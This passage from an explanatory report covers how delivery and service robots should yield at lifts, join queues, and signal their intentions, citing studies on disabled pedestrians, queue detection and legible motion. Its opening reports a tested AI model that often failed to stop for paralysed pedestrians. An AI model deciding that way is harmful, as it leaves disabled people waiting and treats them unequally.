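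The model may have inferred that a paralysed person wasn't going to cross, which would make this more a failure of understanding than of manners, but the pedestrian would still be left waiting. The other models did much better. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of those with any other disability label, and GPT-4o nearly always stopped. All of these models are small or well behind the current ones, and none was controlling a robot at a lift. Still, on average the models yielded more often when they were given no personal details. A robot might treat disabled people better if the software that decides who goes first never receives a guess about who is disabled.

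### What could a robot do instead?

The simplest alternative is for the robot to yield to everyone, so that nobody has to reveal a need and the robot doesn't have to recognise one. Customers would wait longer at busy times, because a robot that boards only when nobody is waiting can miss many lifts. A robot that yields just by stopping can also still be in the way of people like Ackerman and Chaney. At a lift, it would have to wait to one side of the doors and the call button, leaving enough room for a wheelchair to turn. Developers whom Han and colleagues interviewed suggested that a robot on the pavement should similarly plan a new route whenever someone approaches the kerb ramp it is about to use.

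Giving everybody a wide margin has the same advantage, but it takes floor space. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, a Starship robot about 57 centimetres across leaves 93 centimetres if it stays against the wall. US standards for accessible routes in buildings generally require 91.5 centimetres, so a wheelchair can just get by. FedEx's larger Roxo robot, at 71 centimetres, leaves only 79, so it would have to stay out of that corridor while anyone was using it, or back out when somebody appeared.

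No single margin suits everyone. In *Passable for Whom?* (2026), 135 people who use mobility aids looked at pictures of obstructed pavements and made 8,883 judgements about whether they could get past. For one obstacle, cane users largely agreed while manual wheelchair users were split. AI models can't yet reliably tailor the margin to each person. *VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that models which interpret images often failed to adapt their choice of path and safety criteria to different users. The margin therefore has to suit people who need a lot of room, which slows the robot and keeps it out of some places.

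People could also tell the robot what they need by pressing a button, speaking, using an app or wearing a badge. Early boarding on US flights follows the same principle, which works for needs a camera can't detect. Several of Han and colleagues' interviewees wanted to be able to order a robot off the pavement. But each method leaves some people out. Tomko could not reach down to a Starship robot, and a cane user in one of Han's workshops said that bending over would upset her balance. Voice commands may fail for people with unusual speech or a strong accent. An app only helps people who have installed it, and a blind person may not know that the robot is there. Wearing a badge reveals a person's disability to everyone in the lobby.

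A robot at a lift should believe people who say they need to go first. Some will claim a need they don't have, but wrongly letting someone go first delays the robot by only a few minutes, whereas demanding proof may humiliate a person with an invisible illness. Checks make more sense when a robot asks to go first, as with urgent errands, because a false claim then makes other people wait longer.

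Staff can deal with cases that no rule foresees. At an airport, the assistance team already knows who has booked help, and could tell robots to keep away from a gate or lift for ten minutes without passing on anyone's name or condition. This wouldn't help at an unstaffed station, in an office lobby or on a pavement. Relying on staff also adds to their work. The children's event in Japan had only one robot managing one queue, and it still needed frequent help from its operator.

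A sensible robot would combine these methods by leaving everyone a clear route by default, moving further away when anyone asked, and obeying staff. Detecting wheelchairs could also be useful if the robot used it only to give people extra help, such as more time at the doors. Failing to detect a cane would then matter less, because its owner would still get the default treatment, which would be good enough for most people.

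### When the robot works for a disabled person

Robots and other devices can also help disabled people take their place in a queue under the same rules as everyone else, without others having to give way. Blind people may not be able to tell where a line ends or when the person in front has moved. In 2021, Kuribayashi and colleagues presented LineChaser, a smartphone system that uses the phone's camera and depth sensor to find people nearby and work out which are in line. It uses sound and vibration to guide the user to the end of the line, then signals when to step forward. Twelve blind people tested it, and it made them more confident about standing in lines.

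A guide robot, which leads a blind person by a handle, takes up space and chooses the path. So does a wheelchair that steers itself. *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes one that locates pedestrians with two cameras, usually to within 10 centimetres and at worst about 18, and plans its way around them. Passengers should keep their place, and their right to board early, when software does the steering. When the user is present, the machine belongs with them, as a guide dog or an ordinary wheelchair does. They need one place with enough room for both user and machine, and other robots should give way to them as they would to the person alone.

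If a guide robot looks like a delivery robot, bystanders may step in front of it without noticing the person behind, or resent it for going first. Its design should make its connection to the user obvious, which is easier when the user is holding on to it than when it follows a few metres behind. In one of Han's workshops, a cane user and a researcher designed a robot that carries its user's belongings, and considered showing an avatar of that user on its screen. Bystanders would then know whom the robot served without learning why that person needed it.

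A robot running an errand alone for a disabled person should usually queue like any other customer's robot. The earlier argument about customers suggests that it may keep its user's turn, but priority usually exists because of a person's physical needs. Someone who can't stand for long goes first so that they don't have to stand, and a robot sent in their place doesn't have that difficulty. The robot should get priority if its user is waiting in pain or can't leave a platform until it returns, because the delay then affects the person the priority is meant to protect.

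Disabled people may not want more than that. In another of Han's workshops, Adrianne, a wheelchair user with limited use of her hands, helped design a robot to fetch groceries from high shelves. When the roboticist working with her admitted that it would be slower than a human assistant, she said it would be fine if it took three times as long, because she wanted to shop without having to ask people for help.

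## How does a robot recognise a queue and join the end of it?

A robot can keep its customer's turn only if it joins the queue at the end. People usually see where that is at a glance, but ordinary navigation software doesn't represent queues at all. Given a café counter as a destination, it plans a short path that avoids collisions, and it treats a gap between two customers like any other free floor. The airport cleaning robot that Brown and colleagues filmed turning into a café queue treated the gap in the same way.

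### Why avoiding collisions isn't enough

Banisetty, Forer and colleagues (2019), in *Socially-Aware Navigation*, give the formula with which a widely used navigation program compares possible movements:

cost = α × path + β × goal + γ × heading + δ × obstacles

The terms measure how far the robot has travelled, how far it still has to go, how far it has strayed from its planned route, and how close it is to hitting something. The Greek letters are weights. The program picks the movement with the lowest weighted total, without taking into account who arrived first.

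If customers stand a metre apart, measured centre to centre, and each takes up 30 centimetres from front to back, a robot 50 centimetres wide fits into the 70-centimetre gap between them. In the gap behind the first customer, the robot would be about a metre and a half from the counter, compared with about five metres at the back of a line of four, so a planner that only tries to get close to the counter would choose the gap. In simulations by Banisetty and colleagues, the ordinary planner stopped beside the person at the desk in one layout and between the first two people in another.

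To join a queue properly, a robot has to work out where the queue ends. Keeping its distance from people is not enough. A robot that has to stay a metre and a half from everybody won't enter a gap in the queue, but it can still wait at the side of the counter, ahead of everyone in it.

### A chain of personal spaces

*Social Behavioral Robot that Stands in Line* (Nakauchi and Simmons, 1999) describes an early robot that went to buy coffee, recognised a line of waiting people and took its place in it.

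The robot found people by stereo vision, which uses two cameras side by side. A nearby person appears in noticeably different places in the two images, and a distant person in almost the same place. The distance follows from

Z = f × B / d

where *Z* is the distance to the person, *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the distance between the cameras, and *d* is the shift between the two images in pixels. With cameras 12 centimetres apart and a focal length of 500 pixels, a person two metres away shifts by 30 pixels, and an error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 7 centimetres. At six metres the shift is only 10 pixels, and the same error changes the distance by about 60 centimetres. That is a large part of the space between two people in a queue, so a robot should check the end of the line again as it gets closer.

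The robot next estimated which way each person faced, because two people a metre apart who face each other are probably talking, while a person facing someone else's back is probably queuing. It then modelled the line as a chain of personal spaces, in which each person stands just behind the space of the one in front. To join the queue, the robot stood behind the person in the chain who had nobody behind them.

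People let strangers stand closer to them in a queue than in an empty hall, so the model needs a size for personal space that is realistic for queues. For *A Social Robot that Stands in Line* (2000), Nakauchi and Simmons therefore measured the space people keep when they form lines. They demonstrated the system on a robot that could buy a cup of coffee while people waited for service.

How much distance a robot should keep from others in a queue is still a matter of judgement. Banisetty's planner penalises a robot for coming within 1.5 metres of anyone. But the queue-managing robot built by Edirisinghe and colleagues treated a 1.5-metre gap as a sign that a visitor might not be moving up. A delivery robot that kept the full 1.5 metres would seem inattentive by that standard, and probably to the people behind it too.

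The guard robot used a simpler method, based on distance alone. A laser scanner on a pole measured its surroundings, and software removed everything that appeared on a stored map of the hall. The software treated any remaining object roughly the size of a human body as a person, and tracked people up to 15 metres away ten times a second. The researchers had marked out in advance where the queue could form. Anyone who entered that area and came within 1.5 metres of the last person in line became the new last person. This works well where an organiser has laid out a queue, but a delivery robot will often meet queues that are not marked on its map.

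### Making the end of the line the goal

Banisetty and colleagues give the robot a "social goal", a suitable place to wait before it goes to its real destination. At a counter with a queue, this is the end of the line. Their planner adds two penalties to the ordinary cost. The first keeps the robot out of gaps between people. For a person *D* metres away, it is e^(1/*D*) if *D* is 1.5 or less, which gives 2.7 at one metre, 7.4 at half a metre and about 55 at 25 centimetres. The second draws the robot to the back of the line. It is e^*S* when the robot is *S* metres from its social goal, which gives 1 at the goal and 20 at three metres.

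Every tenth of a second, the planner simulates a range of speeds and turns, and discards any that would cause a collision. It then looks for movements that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another, and uses a mathematical transformation to choose among them. It doesn't add up the penalties with fixed weights, because the best balance may change with the situation. In three simulated layouts and one real lobby, the robot joined the back of the line.

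In the first version of the planner, a person picked the social goal by hand. Banisetty and Feil-Seifer (2018), in *Towards a Unified Planner For Socially-Aware Navigation*, proposed that the robot could find this goal by fitting a straight line through the people it detected, and the later planner does this. *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning* (2024) instead trains a network to draw a U-shaped barrier around the queue, so the robot can approach the counter only from the back of the queue.

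The line-fitting method assumes that the robot has already recognised the queue, which is the step people find easiest. Banisetty and Feil-Seifer left the job of telling a person in a queue from one who is just standing and talking to a separate system, which they were still developing.

### A worked example

Put the counter at the point (0, 0) and measure everything in metres. Four people are waiting.

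| Person | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| D | 4.0 | −0.1 |

The robot fits a line of the form y = mx + c. With the usual method, least squares, the slope is

m = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = −0.2 / 5 = −0.04

where x̄ = 2.5 and ȳ = 0 are the averages. The constant is c = ȳ − m·x̄ = 0.1, so the line is y = −0.04x + 0.1.

The robot then draws a circle around the last person, D, with a radius equal to the distance it wants to keep. If that is one metre, the circle is

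(x − 4)² + (y + 0.1)² = 1

The line crosses it at about (3.0, −0.02) and (5.0, −0.1). The first point is almost on top of C. The planner keeps the point further from the counter, so the robot waits at (5.0, −0.1), a metre behind D.

Now suppose that D is standing at (4.0, 1.9) to read a menu on the wall, and isn't queuing. If the robot counts D as part of the queue, the slope becomes 2.8 / 5 = 0.56 and the line is y = 0.56x − 0.9. The same calculation sends the robot to (5.0, 1.9). The real queue ends with C, so the robot should be at about (4.0, 0.0), but it is waiting behind D, 2.1 metres away. The next customer will correctly stand behind C, and the robot will lose its turn.

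The guard robot's distance rule would have avoided this mistake, because D is 2.06 metres from C. But if D had been reading the menu at (3.8, 0.9), only 1.1 metres from C, the rule would have put D in the queue. A stricter limit would exclude more bystanders, but it would also exclude customers who leave a large gap, and the robot would then step in front of them. Distance alone can't separate these cases, so it helps if the robot also checks which way people are facing and whether they move up when the line does.

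### When nobody has formed a line

Outside a shop or around a stall, people often wait in a loose group but still have a fair idea of whose turn it is. In *Social Common Sense Modeling of a Spread-out Queue in Public Space*, Uotani, Kanbara and colleagues (2017) built a robot that hands flyers to people waiting like this. It infers the order from each person's position relative to the robot and from the order each person recognises.

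Position alone can mislead a robot about who is next. The man nearest the robot may have arrived after a woman further back, and both may know she is ahead of him. If the robot served him first, she would have good reason to feel overlooked, and he might be embarrassed.

*Social Common Sense Modeling of a Spread-out Queue in Public Space* reports an experiment in a public space in which the robot handed out flyers in an appropriate order. The robot could also advise a customer who cut into the line. To do this, it must infer the order correctly, or it would correct somebody who had waited their turn.

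*Social Intelligence for Customer Service Robots and Robotic Signage* (Hagita, Miyashita and colleagues, 2017) describes the larger project that included the flyer robot. Shop staff had told the team that knowing the order in which to serve customers is important. Twenty people with customer service experience then watched videos of a robot handing out flyers with and without the model, and judged the robot with the model to be significantly fairer to customers. However, none of these viewers was waiting for a turn.

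A robot that serves people in a queue needs to work out the whole order, but a robot joining the queue only needs to identify who was there when it arrived. It can then take its turn once they have all been served, ahead of anyone who came later. People do much the same when they walk into a crowded shop and ask who is last. The difficulty is keeping track of everyone, because a robot that loses track of people as often as the software did in the Montreal car park could mistake those who were there before it for new arrivals.

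### Bends, branches and bags

A straight line is a poor model for a queue that doubles back. If six people stand a metre apart at (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 1), with the counter again at (0, 0), the fitted line is y = 0.5, which runs between the two rows. Even if the robot knows that the person at (1, 1) is last, the calculation sends it to about (1.9, 0.5), in the middle of the queue and half a metre from the second person.

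A chain handles bends better because each link depends only on neighbours. But the two rows here are also a metre apart, so a chain based on distance could jump from the second person to the fifth. To avoid this, the robot needs to detect which way people face or where the barriers are. Even with its operator's help, the guard robot needed staff to step in when visitors formed a queue in the wrong direction.

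If a line branches, it has two ends. The robot can join either one if the branches lead to separate counters, but they may instead merge further on. A robot that can't see where they lead should ask a member of staff, as many people would.

Where customers take a numbered ticket, they don't have to stand in order. They may be sitting down, looking at the shelves or standing outside, so a robot can't find the end of the queue with a camera. It can still join if the shop's ticket system can issue it a number. This is probably the easiest case to get right, provided that somebody connects the robot to the ticket system.

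Families seldom stand in single file. At the children's event, two mothers and their children waited as a group, and the guard robot asked them to line up along the chain that marked the queue. A robot that is only joining the queue doesn't need to rearrange them and can treat the group as one place and stand behind all of it. A child who wanders off is a harder problem, because a robot that mistakes the child for the last person in line will follow.

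A robot can also miss bags, because software that looks for human-sized shapes, like the guard robot's, will ignore a suitcase left to hold a place. The robot's collision sensors will still stop it from hitting the suitcase, but it may wait in front of the suitcase and take the owner's place. A robot that saw the owner walk away could keep the place open for a few minutes, as people do, but one that arrived later would have to guess whether the suitcase was holding a place.

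At a boarding gate, the robot should get its place from the airline's staff or system, and wait away from the crowd until it has one. The crowd has no end to join, and remembering who arrived first doesn't help because the airline sets the order.

### The best results so far

Newer systems also try to work out who belongs to the queue. *Where Should I Join?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that receives an instruction such as "Join the queue at the coffee stall" and must find the right people and a place to stand. The system is intended for guide robots and self-driving mobility scooters.

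Among *N* people there are 2^*N* − 1 − *N* possible groups of two or more (1,048,555 for 20 people), so checking every group would take too long. The software instead splits the crowd repeatedly where people are loosely connected, trying several cuts each time because the edge of a group is often unclear. A trained model compares each candidate group with the image and the instruction, and picks the best match. A second model, trained on 10,000 simulated scenes, then maps where the robot could stand and which way it should face.

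The researchers tested the system on 42 real scenes: 15 queues, 15 conversations and 12 audiences. For a queue, an answer counted as valid if it placed the robot 0.5 to 1.2 metres from the last person, facing within 30 degrees of the queue's direction. The table combines the results for all three kinds of group.

| Method | Valid place and direction | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fang's system | 89.8% | 1.1 seconds |
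| GPT-5.5, shown examples | 59.8% | 49 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash, shown examples | 53.6% | 28 seconds |
| Hand-written rules, told who is in the group | 64.3% | – |
| Fang's system, told who is in the group | 94.8% | – |

GPT-5.5, a general-purpose AI model, was slightly better than Fang's system at picking out the right people. It scored 0.83 against 0.81 on a measure that penalises both missing members and including outsiders. A specialised group detector from 2025 scored 0.57, although it had no description of which group to look for. GPT-5.5 had more trouble choosing where the robot should stand. It usually had the robot facing the right way, but put it in a valid position only 61% of the time. Newer general models may well do better, but they would have to be much faster, since several people can join a queue in 49 seconds.

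Knowing who belongs to the group matters most in queues. A robot that overlooks the last person in a queue cuts in, whereas it can usually still find a reasonable place in an audience after overlooking one person. In one scene, a customer stood twice as far from the next person as the others did, and the system could leave that customer out. Its simulated queues were straight apart from small random shifts, so the test results may not apply well to queues that double back.

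Fang and colleagues also ran the system on Spot, a four-legged robot. When the queue stayed the same, Spot joined it successfully in four of five attempts. It also succeeded in four of five when another person joined the queue while it was on its way. To avoid reacting to every passer-by, it changed its destination only after the new person had appeared as a member of the queue in three successive images. It hit nobody. Eight successes in ten is encouraging, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

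A robot that can't tell whether someone is queuing should assume they are. If it is wrong, it loses a little time, whereas the opposite mistake puts it in front of a person who was there first. It could also ask the person, and if anyone says they were ahead of it, it should go behind them without arguing.

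## How can a robot show that it is waiting, giving way or going first?

A robot that stops near a lift may be letting people go first, or it may have lost track of its position, met an obstacle or paused while its software finds a new route. These look much the same to a bystander, which was the problem at the airport.

People who work near robots can misread a stop too. In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper report on interviews and trials with Amazon warehouse workers. One worker saw a robot stop abruptly for no apparent reason and concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person, although the worker did not yet know whether it could detect people.

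### Legible and predictable motion

Legibility is how easily an observer can tell from a robot's motion what it is about to do. Predictability is how well the motion matches what someone would expect if they already knew the robot's goal. Suppose a robot is coming down a corridor towards a person and will pass on the left. Driving straight ahead and swerving at the last moment may be predictable, but the person can't tell which side the robot will take until it swerves. Moving left earlier than necessary is more legible.

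*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) uses probability to distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Let *g* be the robot's intention and *s* the part of its path that the person has seen. Predictable motion maximises P(*s* | *g*), the probability of that path given the intention, while legible motion maximises P(*g* | *s*), the probability of the intention given the path. If a robot passing on the left starts the same way as one passing on the right, the start of its path can be predictable, but the person can't use it to infer which side the robot will take.

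To estimate what a person believes, the planner works out a cost C(*s*, *g*) for each possible intention, which is higher when the path so far would be a poor way of carrying out that intention. The person's belief is then

P(g | s) = exp(−C(s, g) / λ) / Σ exp(−C(s, g′) / λ)

where the sum covers all the possible intentions and λ stands for inattention. If the path so far costs 1 for passing on the left and 2 for passing on the right, an observer with λ = 1 is 73% sure that the robot will pass on the left. With λ = 5, as for someone looking at a phone, the figure is only 55%. According to this model, a distracted person needs a bigger or earlier hint.

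Goyal and colleagues tested several kinds of hint on 45 people, who walked up and down a mock corridor two metres wide while a robot drove the other way. The table shows how early in each encounter the two were on course to pass at a comfortable distance, measured back from the moment they were closest.

| What the robot's motion signalled | Seconds before passing |
|---|---|
| Which end of the corridor it was heading for | 0.08 |
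| Nothing in particular | 0.28 |
| A passing side, chosen at random | 1.22 |
| A passing side, adapted to the person's path | 1.16 |
| Whichever passing side was already emerging | 1.63 |

The first signal gave people no useful information, because someone in a corridor can already see which end a robot is heading for and needs to know which side to take. Participants also rated the two versions that adapted to them as the most competent. The times depend on how both the person and the robot move, though, so part of the gain may come from the robot getting out of the way sooner rather than from people understanding it sooner. When participants rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going, their answers did not differ significantly between versions.

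Another 45 people did the same task while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. When the robot reinforced the side on which they were already starting to pass, walker and robot settled on a side 2.35 seconds in advance, compared with 0.81 seconds when the robot gave no signal. The distracted walkers did not rate the robots differently, but they walked more smoothly past the one that signalled a side, so an operator relying only on questionnaires would have missed the benefit.

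### Changing lanes eight metres ahead

A robot can also choose its side long before anybody has to react. In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) describe a delivery robot they developed for the corridors of apartment buildings in Toyota's Woven City in Japan. It normally drives down the middle, but when it detects someone approaching eight metres away, it moves to the left, the customary side in Japan. The robot travels at 0.4 metres per second, so a person walking towards it at 1.2 metres per second would reach it about five seconds later.

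The researchers chose the distance after a pilot study with ten people. Participants found a lane change at six metres uncomfortably close, and some found one at ten metres confusing, presumably because they didn't connect it with themselves. To produce the lane change, the planner adds a penalty to each step of a possible path:

c = 0.5 − 0.5 (v · d)

Here *v* is an arrow along the lane and *d* is an arrow in the direction of the step, both of length one. The penalty is 0 for a step along the lane, 0.5 for a step straight across it, and 1 for a step against it. It applies only while someone is approaching, so the robot can use the whole corridor the rest of the time.

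In the main study, 42 company employees walked towards the robot, and the researchers excluded one who deliberately provoked it. On seven-point scales, the robot averaged 5.15 for safety, 5.49 for smoothness and 5.43 for politeness when it changed lanes. Its safety and smoothness scores were significantly higher than when it held its course, slowed down within 1.2 metres of the person or stopped at that distance. Participants also rated changing lanes as more polite than holding course or slowing down, but not significantly more polite than stopping. Changing lanes did not get people to the end of the corridor any faster.

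The other three robots kept to the left from the start, but they drove 20 centimetres further from the wall than the lane-changing robot did after moving over. Participants may therefore have liked the lane-changing robot partly because it left them more room. In interviews, though, some said they felt safer when the robot visibly reacted to them, which a robot already at the side can't do by changing lanes.

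At blind corners the lane change made no clear difference, because a robot can't react early to a person it can't see. The warehouse workers in Fraune and Knepper's study wanted robots to slow down or stop at such corners, and some suggested a warning sound. Changing lanes also helps little in a packed lift lobby, where the robot rarely has eight clear metres or a free side to move to. It would help more in the corridor leading to the lobby.

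### Backing away from the door

At a doorway or lift, a robot has to show who should go first as well as where it will pass. Hetherington, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction*, showed 102 people online videos of a robot coming towards them as both reached a doorway at the side. The robot used one of five movements to give way:

- **Stop:** it stopped abruptly at the edge of the doorway.
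- **Decelerate:** it began to slow down a metre before stopping.
- **Retreat:** it stopped, then reversed 10 centimetres.
- **Tilt:** it stopped, then turned 40 degrees away from the door.
- **Nudge:** it stopped, then turned towards the door and back twice, rather like a person gesturing "after you".

Viewers correctly said that they should go first 85% of the time after the retreat, and 75% after the stop or the nudge. They also found the retreat significantly easier to understand than stopping, slowing down or tilting. Hetherington and colleagues had expected the nudge to do best because it was the most human-like. It came second on most measures, and the retreat's lead over it could be due to chance.

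In all five test videos the robot was giving way, so a viewer who always answered "me" would have scored 100%. The figures therefore can't show how well people would distinguish a yielding robot from one about to drive through. The differences in score between movements are more informative, because a general tendency to answer "me" would raise all the scores.

In *Back-off*, Reinhardt, Prasch and Bengler reached a similar result at about the same time. They showed videos of four movements to 167 people at a university and in public places, and found the backward movement the most legible. According to *You Are In My Way*, a later paper on robot signals, almost twice as many people understood that the robot was giving way when it moved backward as when it stopped and waited. Standing still is probably the weakest of these signals, even though it seems the obvious way to be polite.

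NAVER LABS Europe's robot lets people enter a lift first by moving slowly backwards with pulsing blue lights. Most participants in a user experiment understood the signal and thought it polite because people do much the same. The laboratory doesn't report how many people took part.

A robot can give way by backing up if this clears the person's path, but it should move aside if backing up would block that path. Hetherington and colleagues also ask how people standing behind the robot would react, which matters at a lift, where others may be waiting. Workers in Fraune and Knepper's study felt uneasy when they thought a robot might reverse suddenly, so the robot must check behind it first and then move slowly. *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots* (Reinhardt and Bengler, 2021) suggests that how a robot should back up depends on its size and the observer's viewpoint.

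A robot can also easily make a small movement by accident, and Naver's participants took even unplanned movements as deliberate. If a robot moves back 10 centimetres to correct its position at the lift doors, someone may take this as an invitation and step in front of it. Engineers who use backing away as a signal should stop the robot from making similar movements for other reasons while people are near.

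### Asking to go first without speaking

Naver's robot claims a lift by moving forward, which people found aggressive, while sounding an alert and showing its direction with a blue light. Most participants understood this signal too, but unlike a polite spoken request, it can't give a reason.

People's response to a pushy signal may change as they get used to it. In *I Get It Already!*, Knight, Lee and colleagues (2017) mounted a wooden chair on a robot vacuum cleaner and had a hidden operator drive it. Each of the 28 participants stood at a high table doing a word puzzle while the chair tried to get past. It approached three times, using a different gesture each time, in random order: driving forwards and backwards, turning from side to side, or pausing. The table shows how often people moved out of its way.

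| Encounter | Pause | Side to side | Forwards and backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Second | 20% | 44% | 0% |
| Third | 25% | 60% | 10% |

When people first encountered the robotic chair, only driving forwards and backwards got anybody to move. People who saw its other gestures thought it wanted attention or was offering them a seat. By the second encounter, people had often seen the chair squeeze past, and driving forwards and backwards, at first the most informative gesture, had become the least effective. Some participants had found this gesture threatening, and one described the chair as charging at them.

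Knight and colleagues conclude that a robot should be informative at first and avoid over-communicating later. This is plausible, but each percentage in the table comes from only about nine people. People rated the gestures' politeness in the expected order, from the pause (most polite) to driving forwards and backwards (least polite), but the differences were not statistically significant. Turning from side to side was supposed to be gentle, but it also made the motor whine, so people rated it the most abrupt gesture.

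If the pattern holds, office and airport robots should signal differently. Office workers who meet a robot several times a day soon learn what it does at the lift, so a small movement may be enough. Most airport passengers are meeting the robot for the first time, so it should make its next move obvious, even if a few of them find this rude.

### When somebody or something blocks the way

A robot that can't move at all has to get someone's attention before it can explain what help it needs. Naver's researchers devised a three-step response for a delivery robot whose path or destination is suddenly blocked. The robot starts with soft beeps and faint lights, and its signals become more urgent if nothing changes. In the later steps, it also makes movements that clarify the problem and shows short messages on a screen, politely asking people to step aside or move an object.

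In a test in an airport-like setting, people were more willing to move out of a robot's way than to move somebody else's things for it. Most people would hesitate to move a stranger's suitcase in an airport, whoever asked, so a robot blocked by luggage should probably call staff. Sound combined with text worked best for getting attention and explaining the problem, while the robot's extra movements made little difference.

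*Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), a street study of a delivery robot, supports the same conclusion. Researchers fitted the robot with a moving flagpole to attract passers-by, but engagement did not rise significantly, so they then tried sound. Movement seems to work better on people who are already watching the robot, such as those at a lift door, than on people who haven't noticed it.

Starting quietly makes sense because the first beep is often enough, and opening with a spoken demand will annoy people who were about to move anyway. But the steps have to follow one another at a sensible pace. Naver's researchers found that people expected clear behaviour and timing from the robot, and that small inaccuracies easily disrupted the exchange.

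### Announcements from the lift

Many delivery robots have no good way to speak or display a message, but most lifts already have a loudspeaker. In *Human-facility interaction improving people's understanding of service robots and elevators*, Adachi and Kakio (2025) describe a Mitsubishi Electric system that uses equipment in the building to explain what a robot is doing. They installed it beside a hotel lift in Okinawa, Japan, with a loudspeaker, two light units and a depth camera above the doors.

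When the camera detects a waiting robot, the system shows a blue light and a voice announces that the robot will take the next lift. When the doors open, the light turns green and the voice asks passengers to board first. The light turns red while the robot boards, and the voice asks the passengers inside to wait and everyone else to stay out.

Thirty-one people each rode the lift with the robot four times, with the voice, the lights, both or neither. The doors stayed open for 42.5 seconds on average, which is a long time to wait without an explanation. The voice made the wait feel shorter and made both the lift and the robot seem significantly more likeable, intelligent and safe.

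The lights did not improve people's impressions, and they made the wait feel longer. Some participants never noticed them, and passengers couldn't see them from inside the lift, where they did most of their waiting. The colours themselves were clear enough. In a separate test with pictures of the open lift, participants said they would hesitate less to board with a green or blue light than with a red light or none.

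Some participants thought the lift had spoken and others thought the robot had. Earlier experiments by Kakio and other colleagues also found that people thought better of both machines when either one spoke. A building owner could therefore install one good announcement system and use it with every robot, including cheap ones with no voice. People would also not have to learn different signals for each manufacturer's robot.

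The test was easy in that only one passenger boarded at a time and the later announcements ran on a timer set to the robot's usual boarding time. If six people were getting in, or the robot hesitated at the doors, the announcement to stay out could play while passengers were still boarding. The equipment was on only one floor, and several participants wanted guidance inside the lift and on other floors. People waiting on those floors would also need to know when a robot was about to come out.

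### Who can see, hear and understand the signal?

Words are much clearer than movement or light when conditions are good. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. Viewers answered correctly 14% of the time when the robot gave no signal, which is about the rate expected from guessing among six answers. They were right 44% of the time when it leaned, crouched or gestured with a limb, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text.

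Those last two figures probably overstate how well text works. The robot's messages, such as "TURNING LEFT", nearly matched the answers on the questionnaire, and the researchers enlarged the display in the videos so that everyone could read it. On a knee-high delivery robot in a boarding crowd, other people's legs and luggage would often hide the text.

People understand a robot's signals much less well in person than on video. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) tested the same messages on 97 people online and 139 visitors to a science museum in Munich. A wheeled robot signalled with either a strip of lights or a small humanoid robot riding on top, which spoke, turned its head and pointed. On average, people understood 65% of the messages online but only 35% in the museum, and understanding fell most for the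 lights. The museum visitors stood in an enclosed area and were paying attention to the robot, so passengers hurrying to a gate might understand even less.

| Message | Understood from lights | Understood from speech and gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for attention | 39% | 85% |
| About to turn | 33% | 77% |
| Something has gone wrong | 77% | 91% |

These figures combine the online and museum results. Red lights for a fault did fairly well because people already associate red with danger. Sweeping yellow lights, modelled on a car's indicators, did badly. Warehouse workers in Fraune and Knepper's study had asked for indicators like a car's, but some didn't recognise the lights on one robot as turn signals.

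For a blocked path, the lights scored higher than speech and gestures, with 77% of people correctly choosing "an error occurred" after the lights and 54% after the spoken message. But the spoken message asked people to clear the obstacle, and the questionnaire didn't offer that as an answer, so someone who chose "tried to get attention" had arguably understood it well. A red light also doesn't show bystanders what to move.

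Which signal works also depends on who is nearby, as the next table shows.

| Signal | Blind person | Deaf person | Noisy crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Misses it | Can see it | Other people may hide it |
| Light | Misses it | Can see it | Visible if high up, but often unclear |
| Beep | Can hear it, but may not know what it means | Misses it | Easily lost, and hard to tell whom it is for |
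| Text | Misses it | Can read it in a familiar language | Hard to see except from close by |
| Speech | Can understand it in a familiar language | Misses it | Easily drowned out |

No single signal reaches everybody, so a robot should give important messages both audibly and visibly. Cohen and colleagues found that adding a second signal did not improve on text or speech alone, but their averages can't show what it would do for someone who misses the first, as a blind or deaf person may. People who are both deaf and blind would still need help from staff, or a robot that keeps well clear of them.

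Speech has drawbacks even for people who hear it clearly. Naver's researchers avoided it because a robot that talks may seem to understand more than it does. People who work near the lift would also tire of hearing the same announcement on every trip. A robot could use movement for routine yielding, and save speech and text for when it wants to go first, needs help or gets no response.

### Signals with support from more than one study

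Backing away is the best-supported way for a robot to yield. Two teams found it clearer than standing still, and Naver's tests at a lift support that finding. The first two studies used videos, so it is still uncertain how well backing away works among people who aren't watching the robot. For passing in a corridor, Goyal's and Shiba's experiments, in which people walked past a real robot, both favour having the robot choose a side early.

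Speech did well in Cohen's videos, in the Munich museum as part of a combined signal, and at the hotel lift. The hotel study measured what people thought of the robot and how long the wait felt, but not whether they understood the announcements. Edging forward to go first worked at Naver's lift and when people first met the robotic chair, but people disliked it both times. Lights on their own have the weakest record, except for red as a sign that something is wrong.

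Most of these experiments had one person facing one robot. When a robot backs away from a lift with six people waiting, they can see that it is giving way, but not to whom. That may not matter if the lift has room for all six, but if it has room for only two, they still have to sort out the order among themselves.

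## How can queue and boarding rules be written down for a robot?

A robot's software has to decide whether to give way before the robot signals that it will. A person can follow "let people out first" without further instruction, but an engineer also has to decide how much the rule matters compared with a customer's wait, and what the robot should do if it is already in the doorway when someone at the back of the lift decides to get out. The answers depend a good deal on the form in which the engineer writes the rule.

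### Constraints, penalties and ranked lists

A hard constraint forbids some actions altogether. The robot picks the plan *x* with the lowest cost *f* among those that stay within every limit *g*:

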